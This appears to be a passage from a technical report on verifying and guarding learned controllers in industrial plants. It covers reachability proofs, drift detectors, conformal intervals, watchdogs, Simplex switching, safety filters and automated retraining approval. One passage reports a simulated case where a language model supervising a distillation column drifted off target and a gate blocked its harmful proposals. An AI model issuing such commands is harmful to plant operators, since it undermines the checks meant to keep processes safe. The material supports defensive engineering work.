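Reachability analysis addresses this by following a whole set of states through time. The tool starts with every state the process might begin in, bounds the policy's output over that set, and uses the plant's equations to enclose every state the process could reach one control step later. It then repeats these steps from the new set. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, no run from those starting states can become unsafe within the period examined.

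The enclosures have to be tight because any overestimate carries over to the next step. Suppose the error in melt temperature, e, is between −4 and 4 °C, and the policy halves it at each step by adding u = −0.5e. The next error, e + u, is then between −2 and 2 °C. A tool that treats e and u as independent adds [−4, 4] to [−2, 2] and gets [−6, 6]. After ten steps the real error is at most 0.004 °C, but the tool's bound is 231 °C. Modern tools therefore represent sets in ways that preserve the dependence between variables.

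*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these tools on 12 problems. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The largest systems have 12 state variables, and one of them is a drone that must climb to a set height and stay close to it. Two tools proved that it does so over five seconds, or 50 control steps. One took 33 seconds, while the other divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. A third could prove it only for a range of starting positions and velocities a hundred times narrower.

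A spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables remains unsolved. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set computed by one tool grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance.

How engineers train a controller can greatly affect how easily they can verify it. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. So a plant that wants a proof should tell its supplier before training starts.

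### Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis covers a limited time, such as the drone's five seconds, while a Lyapunov certificate can cover unlimited time. The certificate is a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases at every control step. If this holds throughout the region where V is below some value c, a process that starts in the region can't leave it, and under mild conditions it settles at the target.

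In the temperature example, V = e² works. The error halves at each step, so V falls to a quarter of its previous value, whatever the starting point. With a disturbance of up to 1 °C per step, the error no longer settles at zero, but an error that starts at or below 2 °C stays there, because halving 2 °C and adding 1 °C gives 2 °C. A plant often needs only this weaker guarantee, that the process never leaves a safe region.

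For a complicated system, engineers can train a second neural network to serve as V. How they obtain V doesn't matter, because the verifier checks the conditions at every state in the region. In this year's competition, Ladner and colleagues included 80 such problems for a simplified drone, using a network of 275 parameters. Two tools settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. To make the whole loop one network, the proposers replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

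### What the proof assumes

Every closed-loop proof has this limitation to some degree, because it holds only for the plant model, sensors and disturbances it assumes. In the temperature example, suppose the policy receives the error from three steps earlier. The next error is then the current error e minus half of that old value, which makes the loop unstable, with growing temperature swings. If the policy acts every three minutes, the delay is nine minutes, which is plausible for an extruder. The proof with V = e² is correct, but it assumes there is no such delay.

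A seemingly minor assumption can reverse the result. In a pendulum problem from the report by Sasaki and colleagues, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Three tools modelled this and proved that the pendulum behaves as required. The fourth tool, which can only treat the controller as acting continuously, found a violation.

Engineers can make the assumptions less restrictive by proving the result for a range of delays, heater strengths and sensor errors. A wider range makes the proof harder, and perhaps impossible. Engineers still need evidence that the real plant stays within the range. That evidence comes from measurements, so the bound from clean records applies again. If 30,000 hours of representative records contain no disturbance above 1 °C per step, the 95% upper limit on the rate of larger ones is one in 10,000 hours. The proof can't support a claim that the melt leaves its safe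 range less often than that, unless there is further evidence about what happens during those disturbances.

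## How can a plant tell that a running model no longer fits its conditions?

A proof about a closed loop holds only while the plant stays within the range the proof assumes, and test results have the same limitation. Once the model is running, the plant has to check whether the current input is unfamiliar, whether the relation between inputs and results has changed, and how wrong the next prediction might be. The answers can differ, since a new grade of plastic may be unfamiliar but the model may still predict its results well.

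*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, defines data drift as a change in a model's inputs and concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. It notes that engineers use input changes as a proxy for accuracy because the true results are often unavailable while the model runs.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The simplest test compares each reading with its range in the training records, but this misses unusual combinations of readings. For example, screw speed and melt pressure may normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If the hopper runs low, the speed may be two standard deviations above its average while the pressure is two below, yet each reading passes the range check.

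The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of current readings, μ their averages in the training records, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the signals vary and how they vary together. For two signals that are a and b standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, this becomes (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²). It gives 4.2 when speed and pressure are both two standard deviations high, and 80 when one is high and the other low.

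The distance assumes that normal readings form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If a line makes one grade at 180 °C and another at 220 °C, a reading of 200 °C gets the best possible score even though the line never runs there. Density methods avoid this problem by estimating how many training records lie close to the current reading. They need many more records with each added signal, since dividing each signal into ten bands gives 100 cells for two signals and ten billion for ten signals.

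The Population Stability Index (PSI) compares a batch of recent readings of one signal with the training records. It divides the signal's range into bins and adds up

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of training readings in bin i and qᵢ the share of recent ones. If the training readings split 50/50 between two bins and the recent ones split 70/30, then

PSI = 0.2·ln(0.7/0.5) − 0.2·ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

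This shift would not raise an alarm at the standard industry threshold of 0.2, which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) also used.

The PSI can also exceed the threshold by chance. With ten bins and only 50 recent readings, it averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. Singh simulated 30 days without drift, using census data with 14 columns. The PSI raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two days with 200 records.

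The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. It compares the shares of recent and training readings that fall below each value, and raises an alarm if the largest gap is bigger than chance would explain. In Singh's simulation it raised false alarms on less than one day in 30, but a plant should expect more, because at the usual 5% level, separate daily tests of 14 independent signals should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The test also assumes that readings are independent. One-second readings of a melt temperature are not, yet with an hour of them, a gap of just over two percentage points is enough to trigger an alarm.

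### When the same inputs give different results

Input tests can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs the plant measures. For example, a model might predict the surface roughness of milled parts from spindle speed, feed rate and depth of cut. As the cutting edge wears, the machine runs the same program, so all three inputs look as they did in training while the parts get rougher. According to *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024), plants notice tool wear only after a significant delay or by interrupting the process. Adding motor current as an input may reveal the wear, because a blunt tool needs more force.

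On the artificial data streams in *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that used only inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and results. Detectors that used prediction errors raised alarms even when only the inputs had shifted, a case where the usual response, retraining, would have been wrong. A plant that runs both kinds of detector can more often tell these two types of change apart.

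Error-based monitoring uses the residual, which is the measured result minus the prediction. Suppose the residual for melt temperature normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and wear then adds a lasting 1 °C. An alarm set at 3 °C would take 44 measurements on average to go off. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) finds the change sooner by adding up small excesses:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.5)

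Here e is the residual, and the alarm goes off when g reaches 5. After the change, g grows by about 0.5 per measurement, so detection takes about ten measurements. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the CUSUM also raises slightly fewer false alarms, about one per 940 measurements compared with one per 740. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) monitors the gradient of the model's loss instead.

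Collecting ten measurements takes ten minutes if a sensor reads the melt every minute, but five days, plus the time for analysis, if a laboratory tests the product twice a day. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), collecting and analysing new samples and retraining a soft sensor takes hours or days. Input tests can give an earlier but less reliable warning.

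Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, combine the two methods on seven months of records from an iron-ore sintering plant in China. Their system compares the last five production cycles, about ten hours, with the conditions to which it last adapted. When chemical results arrive from the laboratory, it also smooths the prediction error and acts if the smoothed error stays above a limit for several steps in a row.

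A policy that only chooses actions predicts nothing, so the plant has to run a process model alongside it to get a residual. Tracking error is a poor substitute because feedback can hide a change. If a barrel heater loses a fifth of its power, the controller may hold the temperature by running the heater 25% longer. The tracking error then stays near zero, but the residual grows for a model that predicts temperature from the heater's running time.

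### How wrong a prediction might be

Split conformal prediction puts an interval around the prediction of any model. The plant sets aside some measurements that it did not use for training, say 199, and calculates the absolute error of each prediction. For a 95% interval, it sorts the errors and takes number

⌈0.95 × (199 + 1)⌉ = 190

counting from the smallest. If that error is 1.8 °C and the model now predicts 201 °C, the interval runs from 199.2 to 202.8 °C.

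This works if the 199 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so it has a 190/200, or 95%, chance of being no larger than the 190th smallest of the old errors. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the model doesn't have to be good, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

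The 95% is an average over all conditions, so a rare grade may fall outside its interval every time. Collecting the errors can also take a long time. Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, use conformal prediction for a chemical that their company, Merck, makes in three or four batches a week. At that pace, 199 errors take about a year. During the five years their records cover, a supplier moved production of a raw material to another site, and errors from before the move may be of little use for batches made after it.

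*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a formal version of a stable process. Drift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee lapses when the plant most needs it. Feedback breaks it too, because a new controller takes the process into states other than those in which the plant collected the errors. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), on power-grid control, has this problem even though its calibration runs use almost the same controller, because the final controller adds a safety margin that changes its actions. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately, and the paper checks the coverage by simulation. It also counts each complete run as one calibration example, which avoids treating overlapping stretches of the same run as independent. *Conformal Policy Control*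 (2026) tries to correct for feedback by reweighting the calibration data.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and adjust the interval after every result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and αₜ is the rate used to calculate the current interval. The term errₜ is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, so a miss widens the next interval and a hit narrows it slightly. The step size γ sets how fast the interval adjusts.

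For any sequence of data, the observed miss rate after T predictions provably differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). With the paper's step size γ of 0.005 and a starting value α₁ of 0.05, this bound is 191/T. It therefore takes 19,100 predictions to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target, which is about two weeks at one prediction a minute and about a century at Merck's rate of production. This is a worst case, and a larger step size shortens it but makes the intervals more erratic.

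The more serious weakness is that the guarantee covers only the long-run average. All the misses could come in the few hours after a change of material, and the average would still be correct. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but they need extra assumptions. Laboratory delays also slow the adjustment, because it has to wait for the measured result.

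Fraunhofer IESE, which developed one of the quality models above, also developed the uncertainty wrapper. It surrounds an existing model and estimates the probability that the model's current output is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the wrapper's two parts. One checks whether the input falls within the intended use. The other is a decision tree that sorts situations into groups and calculates an upper limit on each group's error rate, at a chosen confidence level, from data that was not used to build the tree.

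On the pipe line, "wrong" could mean off by more than 2 °C. If one group has 300 calibration cases and no errors, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. If there is also a 2% chance that the input lies outside the intended use, and the plant counts all such outputs as wrong, the combined estimate of the error rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. An engineer can inspect the groups, which is an advantage over a bare score. But the estimates hold only if the calibration data represent actual use, so drift undermines them too. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the method to flow cytometry, a cell-analysis technique with no closed loop.

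### How well detectors work on control data

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added artificial disturbances to both and set each detector to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal readings. For a drifting sensor with occasional dropouts, the best conventional statistical detector flagged all the disturbed readings in both the simulation and the real loop. The best neural network flagged all of them in the simulation but only 10% on the real loop. For an artificial oscillation in the flow, even the best conventional detector flagged only 6% of the disturbed readings on the real loop, compared with 100% in the simulation. A plant should therefore measure detection rates on its own records.

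No detector caught a replay of earlier readings, in the simulation or on the real loop. Old readings look normal, which is another reason to check when each measurement was made. Blakely's detectors were trained and tested on data from the same period, so the study doesn't show how well they would work on later data.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) also measured detection delays. It tested eight detectors on a learned policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, a closed-loop control task but one far from a factory. Each fault lasted up to 334 time steps. The fastest detector detected sensor noise almost immediately but took 81 steps on average to detect a gradual change in how the craft responds. The detector that best separated gradual drift from normal running took 326 steps, because its alarm threshold was the highest score seen in normal operation. It never raised an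 alarm when only the main engine's effect changed. Worn equipment resembles these changes in response more than it resembles sensor noise, so a plant should expect wear to be detected slowly.

Published average delays may not be directly comparable because they treat missed changes differently. Mittag and colleagues count a miss as the full 334 steps. The measure in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) leaves misses out, so a detector that catches only obvious changes can look fast. The framework therefore reports recall separately.

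### False alarms

A detector that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day. If the process really changes once a month, operators will see about 2,600 false alarms for every true one and will soon stop checking alarms.

A common remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 32 years if successive checks were independent, but checks on a slow process are far from independent. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check, the 86 false alarms a day come in about nine clusters, of which seven last for at least three checks. Checking every ten minutes helps more, because it cuts the number of checks to 144 a day and makes them less dependent on one another. It can delay detection by up to ten minutes, which is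 acceptable for screw wear but too long for a pressure peak.

### From a warning to a handover

The right alarm threshold depends on the response the alarm triggers. A response that costs c and prevents a loss of L is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem exceeds c/L. For example, if undetected drift would produce €5,000 of scrap, an extra €50 laboratory sample that would catch the drift in time is worth taking when the probability of drift exceeds 1%. Switching the line to the fallback controller, which costs €1,000 in lost efficiency, is worthwhile only above 20%.

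A plant can therefore set several thresholds on the same score. Zhao and colleagues use three, and a larger shift in the inputs leads to more extensive retraining. For the pipe line, the plant could start from the number of false alarms it will tolerate for each response. These figures are illustrative and assume one check every ten minutes:

| Response | Tolerable false alarms | False-alarm rate per check |
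|---|---|---|
| Warning on the operator's screen | One a day | 0.7% |
| Extra laboratory sample | One a week | 0.1% |
| Narrower band for the model's setpoints | One a month | 0.02% |
| Handover to the fallback controller | One a year | 0.002% |

With the strict threshold for a handover, the detector will miss small changes at first. The laboratory sample partly compensates, because a bad result can justify a handover that the detector's score alone would not. Where a missed change could injure someone, this calculation is unsuitable and the plant needs an independent safety function. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such alarms cannot guarantee safety.

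The response to an alarm should also depend on its cause. If a thermocouple reads 15 degrees too low, a fallback controller that uses the same thermocouple will overheat the barrel just as the policy would. When an alarm points to a sensor, the plant should check that sensor and limit the heating in the meantime. Handing control to the fallback controller makes more sense when the sensors agree and the conditions are new to the model.

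## What should stand between the model and the machine?

An alarm protects the extruder only if something then blocks the policy's next command. The simplest runtime guards need a few lines of PLC code, and the most elaborate solve an optimisation problem at every control step.

### Limits and watchdogs

A value limit keeps a setpoint within a fixed range, such as 170 to 210 °C for a barrel zone. A rate limit caps how fast the setpoint may change, say at 2 °C a minute. It would stop a sudden drop from 205 to 175 °C, which the value limit allows.

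The plant also has to decide how to handle a setpoint outside the permitted range. If a software error produces a setpoint of 2,000 °C, it is better to reject it and keep the previous setpoint, because lowering it to the nearest permitted value would heat the barrel to 210 °C on the basis of a meaningless number. Lowering makes more sense when the setpoint is only slightly too high, such as 211 °C.

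If the model's computer crashes, no setpoint arrives for the limits to check. A watchdog covers this case. *Watchdog mechanism*, a page from the automation company Beckhoff's manual, describes one between a PLC and a machine tool's numerical control. The PLC must set a signal to TRUE within a fixed time, and the numerical control then resets it to FALSE and waits for the next one. If the signal doesn't come in time, the numerical control reports an error and needs a restart. A PLC can monitor the computer that runs a learned model in the same way. The signal should come from the loop that calculates the setpoints, because a separate communication program may keep sending it after the model has frozen.

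NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, combines such checks in its recommendation NE 194. This defines a standard interface between a plant's control system and outside applications, such as model predictive control, optimisers and soft sensors. Its main elements are:

- a state machine (a fixed set of states and permitted transitions) that controls how the application switches on and off;
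- a validity check on process data and on the application's outputs, with configurable limits, gradients and freeze times;
- a watchdog that monitors whether the application is available;
- fallback logic for when the application switches off.

A gradient is a rate of change, and a freeze time is how long a value may stay exactly the same before it counts as stuck. A thermocouple reading stuck at 185 °C would pass a range check but fail a freeze-time check.

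NE 194 also covers partial operation and which variables the application may write to. On the extruder, partial operation could mean that an operator takes over one barrel zone while the policy keeps controlling the others. For a soft sensor, NE 194 concentrates on the fallback logic. These requirements all concern the interface, so the extruder can still produce bad pipe with a model that meets them.

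### Fallback controllers and Simplex

A suitable fallback depends on the process. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a large language model chooses purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before a new target takes effect, a gate copies the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and checks nine limits. If the copy breaks one, the column keeps the last target that passed. This works for a column that is running steadily, but a tank that keeps its last inflow may overflow.

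Other fallbacks take over completely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials in two commercial buildings, where a learned agent recommended cooling setpoints and handed control back to the existing control sequence when it had no safe action. A fallback can also be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that uses a predefined roll and pull-up to avoid hitting the ground.

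Even a good fallback controller fails if it takes over too late. The Simplex architecture addresses this with an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller and a decision module that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely and update controllers on running systems. This suits a plant that often retrains its models.

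The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while the state is still recoverable, meaning that this controller can keep the process within its limits from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle, which needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v at maximum deceleration a. The trusted controller must therefore take over while the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

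The same reasoning works for a tank with a floor area of 2 m² and a level limit of 3.0 m. A pump delivers up to 0.05 m³/s, and its flow takes 20 seconds to fall steadily to zero after the trusted controller switches it off. During those 20 seconds, up to 0.5 m³ more enters, which raises the level by 0.25 m if nothing flows out. The tank is therefore recoverable only up to 2.75 m. If the decision module checks every 10 seconds, the level can rise another 0.25 m between checks, so the module must switch to the trusted controller at 2.5 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes it as a common technique to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of a time step.

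The plant also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If this happens as soon as the level drops below 2.5 m, the policy may refill the tank at once, and the two controllers will keep alternating. A lower return threshold, perhaps 2.2 m, makes the switching less frequent.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The plant stays safe only if the trusted controller and the decision module run correctly, which is a good reason to keep them off the model's computer. Both are simpler than the model, so they are easier to test or prove correct.

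### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the policy's command entirely, whereas a safety filter changes it as little as possible. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, describe a filter from Bosch's research department. Let h be a measure of the remaining safety margin. At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the requested one that satisfies

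h(next) ≥ (1 − s)·h(now)

where s, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use. A function h that works in such a rule is a control barrier function.

Take the same tank, now with an inlet valve that responds immediately. The level is 2.8 m, so the margin is 0.2 m. The outflow is 0.01 m³/s, each step lasts 10 seconds, and s is 0.5. The level may then rise by at most 0.1 m in the next step:

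2 m² × 0.1 m = 0.2 m³, or 0.02 m³/s over 10 seconds

permitted inflow = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 m³/s

If the policy requests 0.05 m³/s, the filter cuts this to 0.03. A request for 0.02 would pass unchanged. If the policy keeps requesting 0.05, the level rises to 2.9 m, then 2.95 m, then 2.975 m, approaching the limit without reaching it. With s = 1, the filter would pass the first request in full, and the level would reach exactly 3.0 m in one step. A smaller s makes the filter act earlier and more gently.

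The calculation also has to finish in time. Wabersich and colleagues tested their filter on a real electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimisation problem in advance for every case, which kept the calculation to at most 28 microseconds. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the control loop was supposed to run every 20 milliseconds but took longer in 461 samples. The filter's optimisation took about half a millisecond on average, so a fast solver doesn't guarantee that the whole loop meets its deadline.

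A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead and checks that the machine could still stop safely at the end of the plan. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* compares three such filters on a simulated course with obstacles. They differ in which deviations from the policy's plan they minimize.

| The filter tries to preserve | Mean change to speed command | Mean change to steering command | Closest approach to an obstacle | Time to finish |
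|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the next command | 1.30 m/s | 0.03 rad | 0.17 m | Did not finish |
| All planned commands | 0.01 m/s | 0.07 rad | 1.59 m | 177 s |
| Planned commands and path | 0.02 m/s | 0.08 rad | 1.08 m | 137 s |

The first filter prevented collisions, but its commands jumped back and forth in front of the first obstacle and the loader never got past. The third filter then ran on the real 23-tonne machine. The planned path passed 0.75 m from a wall, so the 3 m wide loader would have hit the wall if it had followed the path exactly. The filter kept the side of the machine about half a metre from the walls. The demonstration is convincing, but it covers only one production cycle.

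When no available command satisfies the rule, the loader's filter continues with the last safe plan, which ends in a stop. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) allows the filter to break its rule at a high penalty, so it always produces a command, but the guarantee applies only when the filter follows the rule. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists up-to-date estimates of the machine's state and a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements for a safety filter.

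### A filter with a faulty sensor

In the tank example, suppose a blockage stops the outflow but the flow sensor still reads 0.01 m³/s. The filter again permits 0.03 m³/s. With nothing flowing out, the level rises by 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m, to 2.95 m. The remaining margin is 0.05 m, so the filter permits 0.015 m³/s, and the level reaches 3.025 m. This exceeds the limit even though the level sensor is accurate and the filter's arithmetic is correct. If the policy's requested inflow stays above what the filter permits, the level eventually settles at 3.1 m, provided the tank is tall enough.

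One remedy is to plan for the worst reading considered possible. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies the filter's rule to every state that could be the true one. In the tank, assuming zero outflow cuts the first permitted inflow to 0.02 m³/s and keeps the level below 3.0 m. But when the actual outflow is 0.01 m³/s, the filter holds the level at or below 2.9 m, so the plant can't use the top 10 cm of the tank.

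The plant could also compare the sensors with one another. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of a simulated industrial control system, uses a mass balance to detect false data. In the tank, the readings imply a level of 2.90 m after the first step, but the level sensor shows 2.95 m. The 0.1 m³ discrepancy reveals the fault before the second step, in time to close the inlet.

Neither remedy replaces a separate safety function when the liquid is dangerous. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) describes overflow protection for a reactor under IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries. The protection uses a level sensor, logic and inlet shutdown valve that are all independent of the ordinary level control. Such a shutdown doesn't use the outflow reading, so a fault in that reading can't disable it.

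### Does a good guard make the model's quality irrelevant?

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call perfect validation of an AI model before deployment "futile" and recommend guarding the whole system's behaviour instead. The argument for this is strong because a learned model may have thousands or millions of parameters and change every month, while a rule such as "keep the level below 3.0 m" is short and stays the same. If the guard enforces the rule whatever the model does, engineers can retrain the model without repeating the safety argument. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also argues for separating safety from performance, although the filters in its experiments are learned approximations without a formal guarantee.

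A guard covers only the hazards somebody described. Yang and Wang tested their monitor on a pedestrian detector in simulated driving, and it caught 29 of 31 failures that the detector did not report. In the other two, the detector classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. They acknowledge that their framework is "only as good as its specifications", and would use each miss to write a new rule. That remedy is less reassuring in a plant, where the first miss may injure someone. Still, validating the model has the same gap, because a hazard that nobody thought of won't be in the test set either.

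Even a known hazard can be hard to describe. In battery recycling, a robot can cause a short circuit by bridging two terminals, but touching only one may be harmless. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) therefore compares a rule about both terminals with simple keep-out zones. It reports how often a hazard occurs and how often the filter intervenes. Reporting both is sensible because a filter could prevent every hazard by blocking all movement.

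Slow damage is difficult for a different reason. Each command may be harmless, but thousands of them wear out a valve or degrade the plastic. If engineers know how to quantify the damage, the guard can also enforce limits over time. For example, a PLC can limit a valve's total movement per hour or the time that plastic spends above 205 °C.

The guard can also cause damage. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives frequent switching near the safety boundary as a reason to prefer Simplex to filters, though Simplex needs a good rule for switching back. The loader results suggest that better filter design can largely solve this problem. A filter may also protect one variable at the expense of another, which is harder to notice. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier filter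 can keep its constraint while other parts of the system's state grow without limit, which would not happen without the filter. For example, stopping a cart at a line may prevent it from moving far enough to keep a pole balanced. The paper gives conditions that rule this out, but engineers can check them during design only if they model more than the protected variable.

Lost performance is easier to measure. In Rosenthal's simulation, the gate blocked none of 120 proposals at the normal operating point and 23 and 25 of 120 at two others. At a fourth, it blocked the first proposal every time, so the column could not run there. In a larger test, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred because the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit. Of the same 590 interventions, 318 corrected proposals that Rosenthal classes as actively harmful, so the two groups overlap. A high intervention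 rate may therefore result from badly chosen limits as much as from a bad model.

Intervention rates from different experiments are hard to compare. In *BALLAST*, the shield blocked about 10% of a learned agent's actions once training had settled, and no violations occurred even early in training. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, which used a real robot, the filter changed 8% of commands in one arrangement and 27% in another, but these commands came from a human operator. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), the paper's own filter intervened on between 11% and 100% of steps in simulated tasks. A filter that intervenes on every step can still be making tiny corrections, so a plant should record the size of corrections as well as their number.

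A record without violations needs the same caution as any other clean record. Tonini and colleagues, from ABB and KTH, simulated three connected tanks for about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety layer, a level left its permitted band, but with the layer none did. By the 3/T rule, 2,000 seconds without a violation support only an upper limit of one violation every 11 minutes.

Better guards can recover some of the lost performance. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for the cost of its future interventions and roughly halves the total intervention cost in a simulated collision-avoidance task. For robots that share a workspace with people, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replayed laser scans recorded while workers and a robot made ten motors. The results suggest that a monitor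 with three-dimensional information can avoid unnecessary stops that a fixed 0.2 m safety margin would cause.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against treating the model as irrelevant. A filter predicts the effect of each command, and its safety margin has to cover the errors in those predictions. A fixed margin covered between 0.3% and 95% of cases, depending on which policy was in control. One filtered policy broke a limit on about 14% of steps in a simulated balancing task, though policies trained with a later method did not. The loader's margin may have a similar weakness, since it equals the largest error in recorded runs, and a new policy might drive the machine differently. Deriving the margin from physical limits that hold for every possible command could avoid this, but such a margin is usually wider and reduces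 performance more.

The defenders are therefore right about a narrow but important kind of guard. If an overflow shutdown has its own sensor and valve and acts early enough for the highest possible inflow, the model's accuracy affects how often the shutdown has to act but not whether it can. The defenders' argument is much weaker for a filter that shares the model's sensors or relies on a margin measured under one policy.

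A guard also does not fix the cause of a bad command. In some of Rosenthal's runs, the language model stopped steering the column toward the product specification. The gate reduced the accumulated purity error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.8, but the column stayed off target. Changing one line of the model's instructions reduced these failures from six runs in ten to none. But with only ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, which is a good reason to keep the gate after making this change.

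## When may a retrained model replace the one in service without human approval?

Guards and fallback controllers limit the damage a bad model can do, but a plant that retrains often must still decide who or what approves each new version. The software that Gu and colleagues describe manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. If their average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product per quarter applies to each pair, that is about ten cycles every working day. An engineer who had to approve ten models a day would probably soon approve them without much thought. In this system, automatic tests decide whether each new version goes into service.

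### From new data to a new model

Each product on each line has a process model, which serves as its digital twin, and a policy trained in that twin. Once a week, a program called the Conductor checks every pair in a plant. It starts a new cycle if performance has fallen, equipment has changed or enough new data have arrived, and it uses tests such as the Population Stability Index to watch for shifts in the sensor data. The cycle has seven stages:

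1. Collect sensor data and check whether they are suitable for training.
2. Train several process models with different neural-network architectures.
3. Test them on production runs kept out of training, and select the best. If none passes, choose other data and try once more.
4. Train several policies in the selected process model, each with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.
5. Test the policies and select the best.
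6. Install the new models on the line's controller, with PID control still running in parallel.
7. Monitor for drift, which can start the next cycle.

A winning candidate replaces the model in service only if it outperforms that model on aggregate metrics and meets absolute thresholds. About 78% of retrained models pass the tests. When only the policy has degraded, the system retrains it in the existing twin, but a new twin always requires a new policy. If the second attempt at a process model fails, or no policy passes, the line runs on PID control.

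The suitability check in the first stage, which Gu and colleagues call data qualification, uses a ratio for each output:

η = (overlap of the specification range with the middle half of the readings) / (width of the specification range)

Suppose a pipe wall must be between 9.9 and 10.1 mm thick and the middle half of the readings lies between 9.96 and 10.02 mm. The ratio of that spread to the tolerance range is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. A data set qualifies if this ratio is between a lower and an upper limit for every output, and if at least 1,000 readings and 20% of the original data remain after removing outliers. Between 8 and 12% of the sets fail. The criteria are meant to select data that includes both good product and product near the tolerance limits, so that the policy can learn where those limits are.

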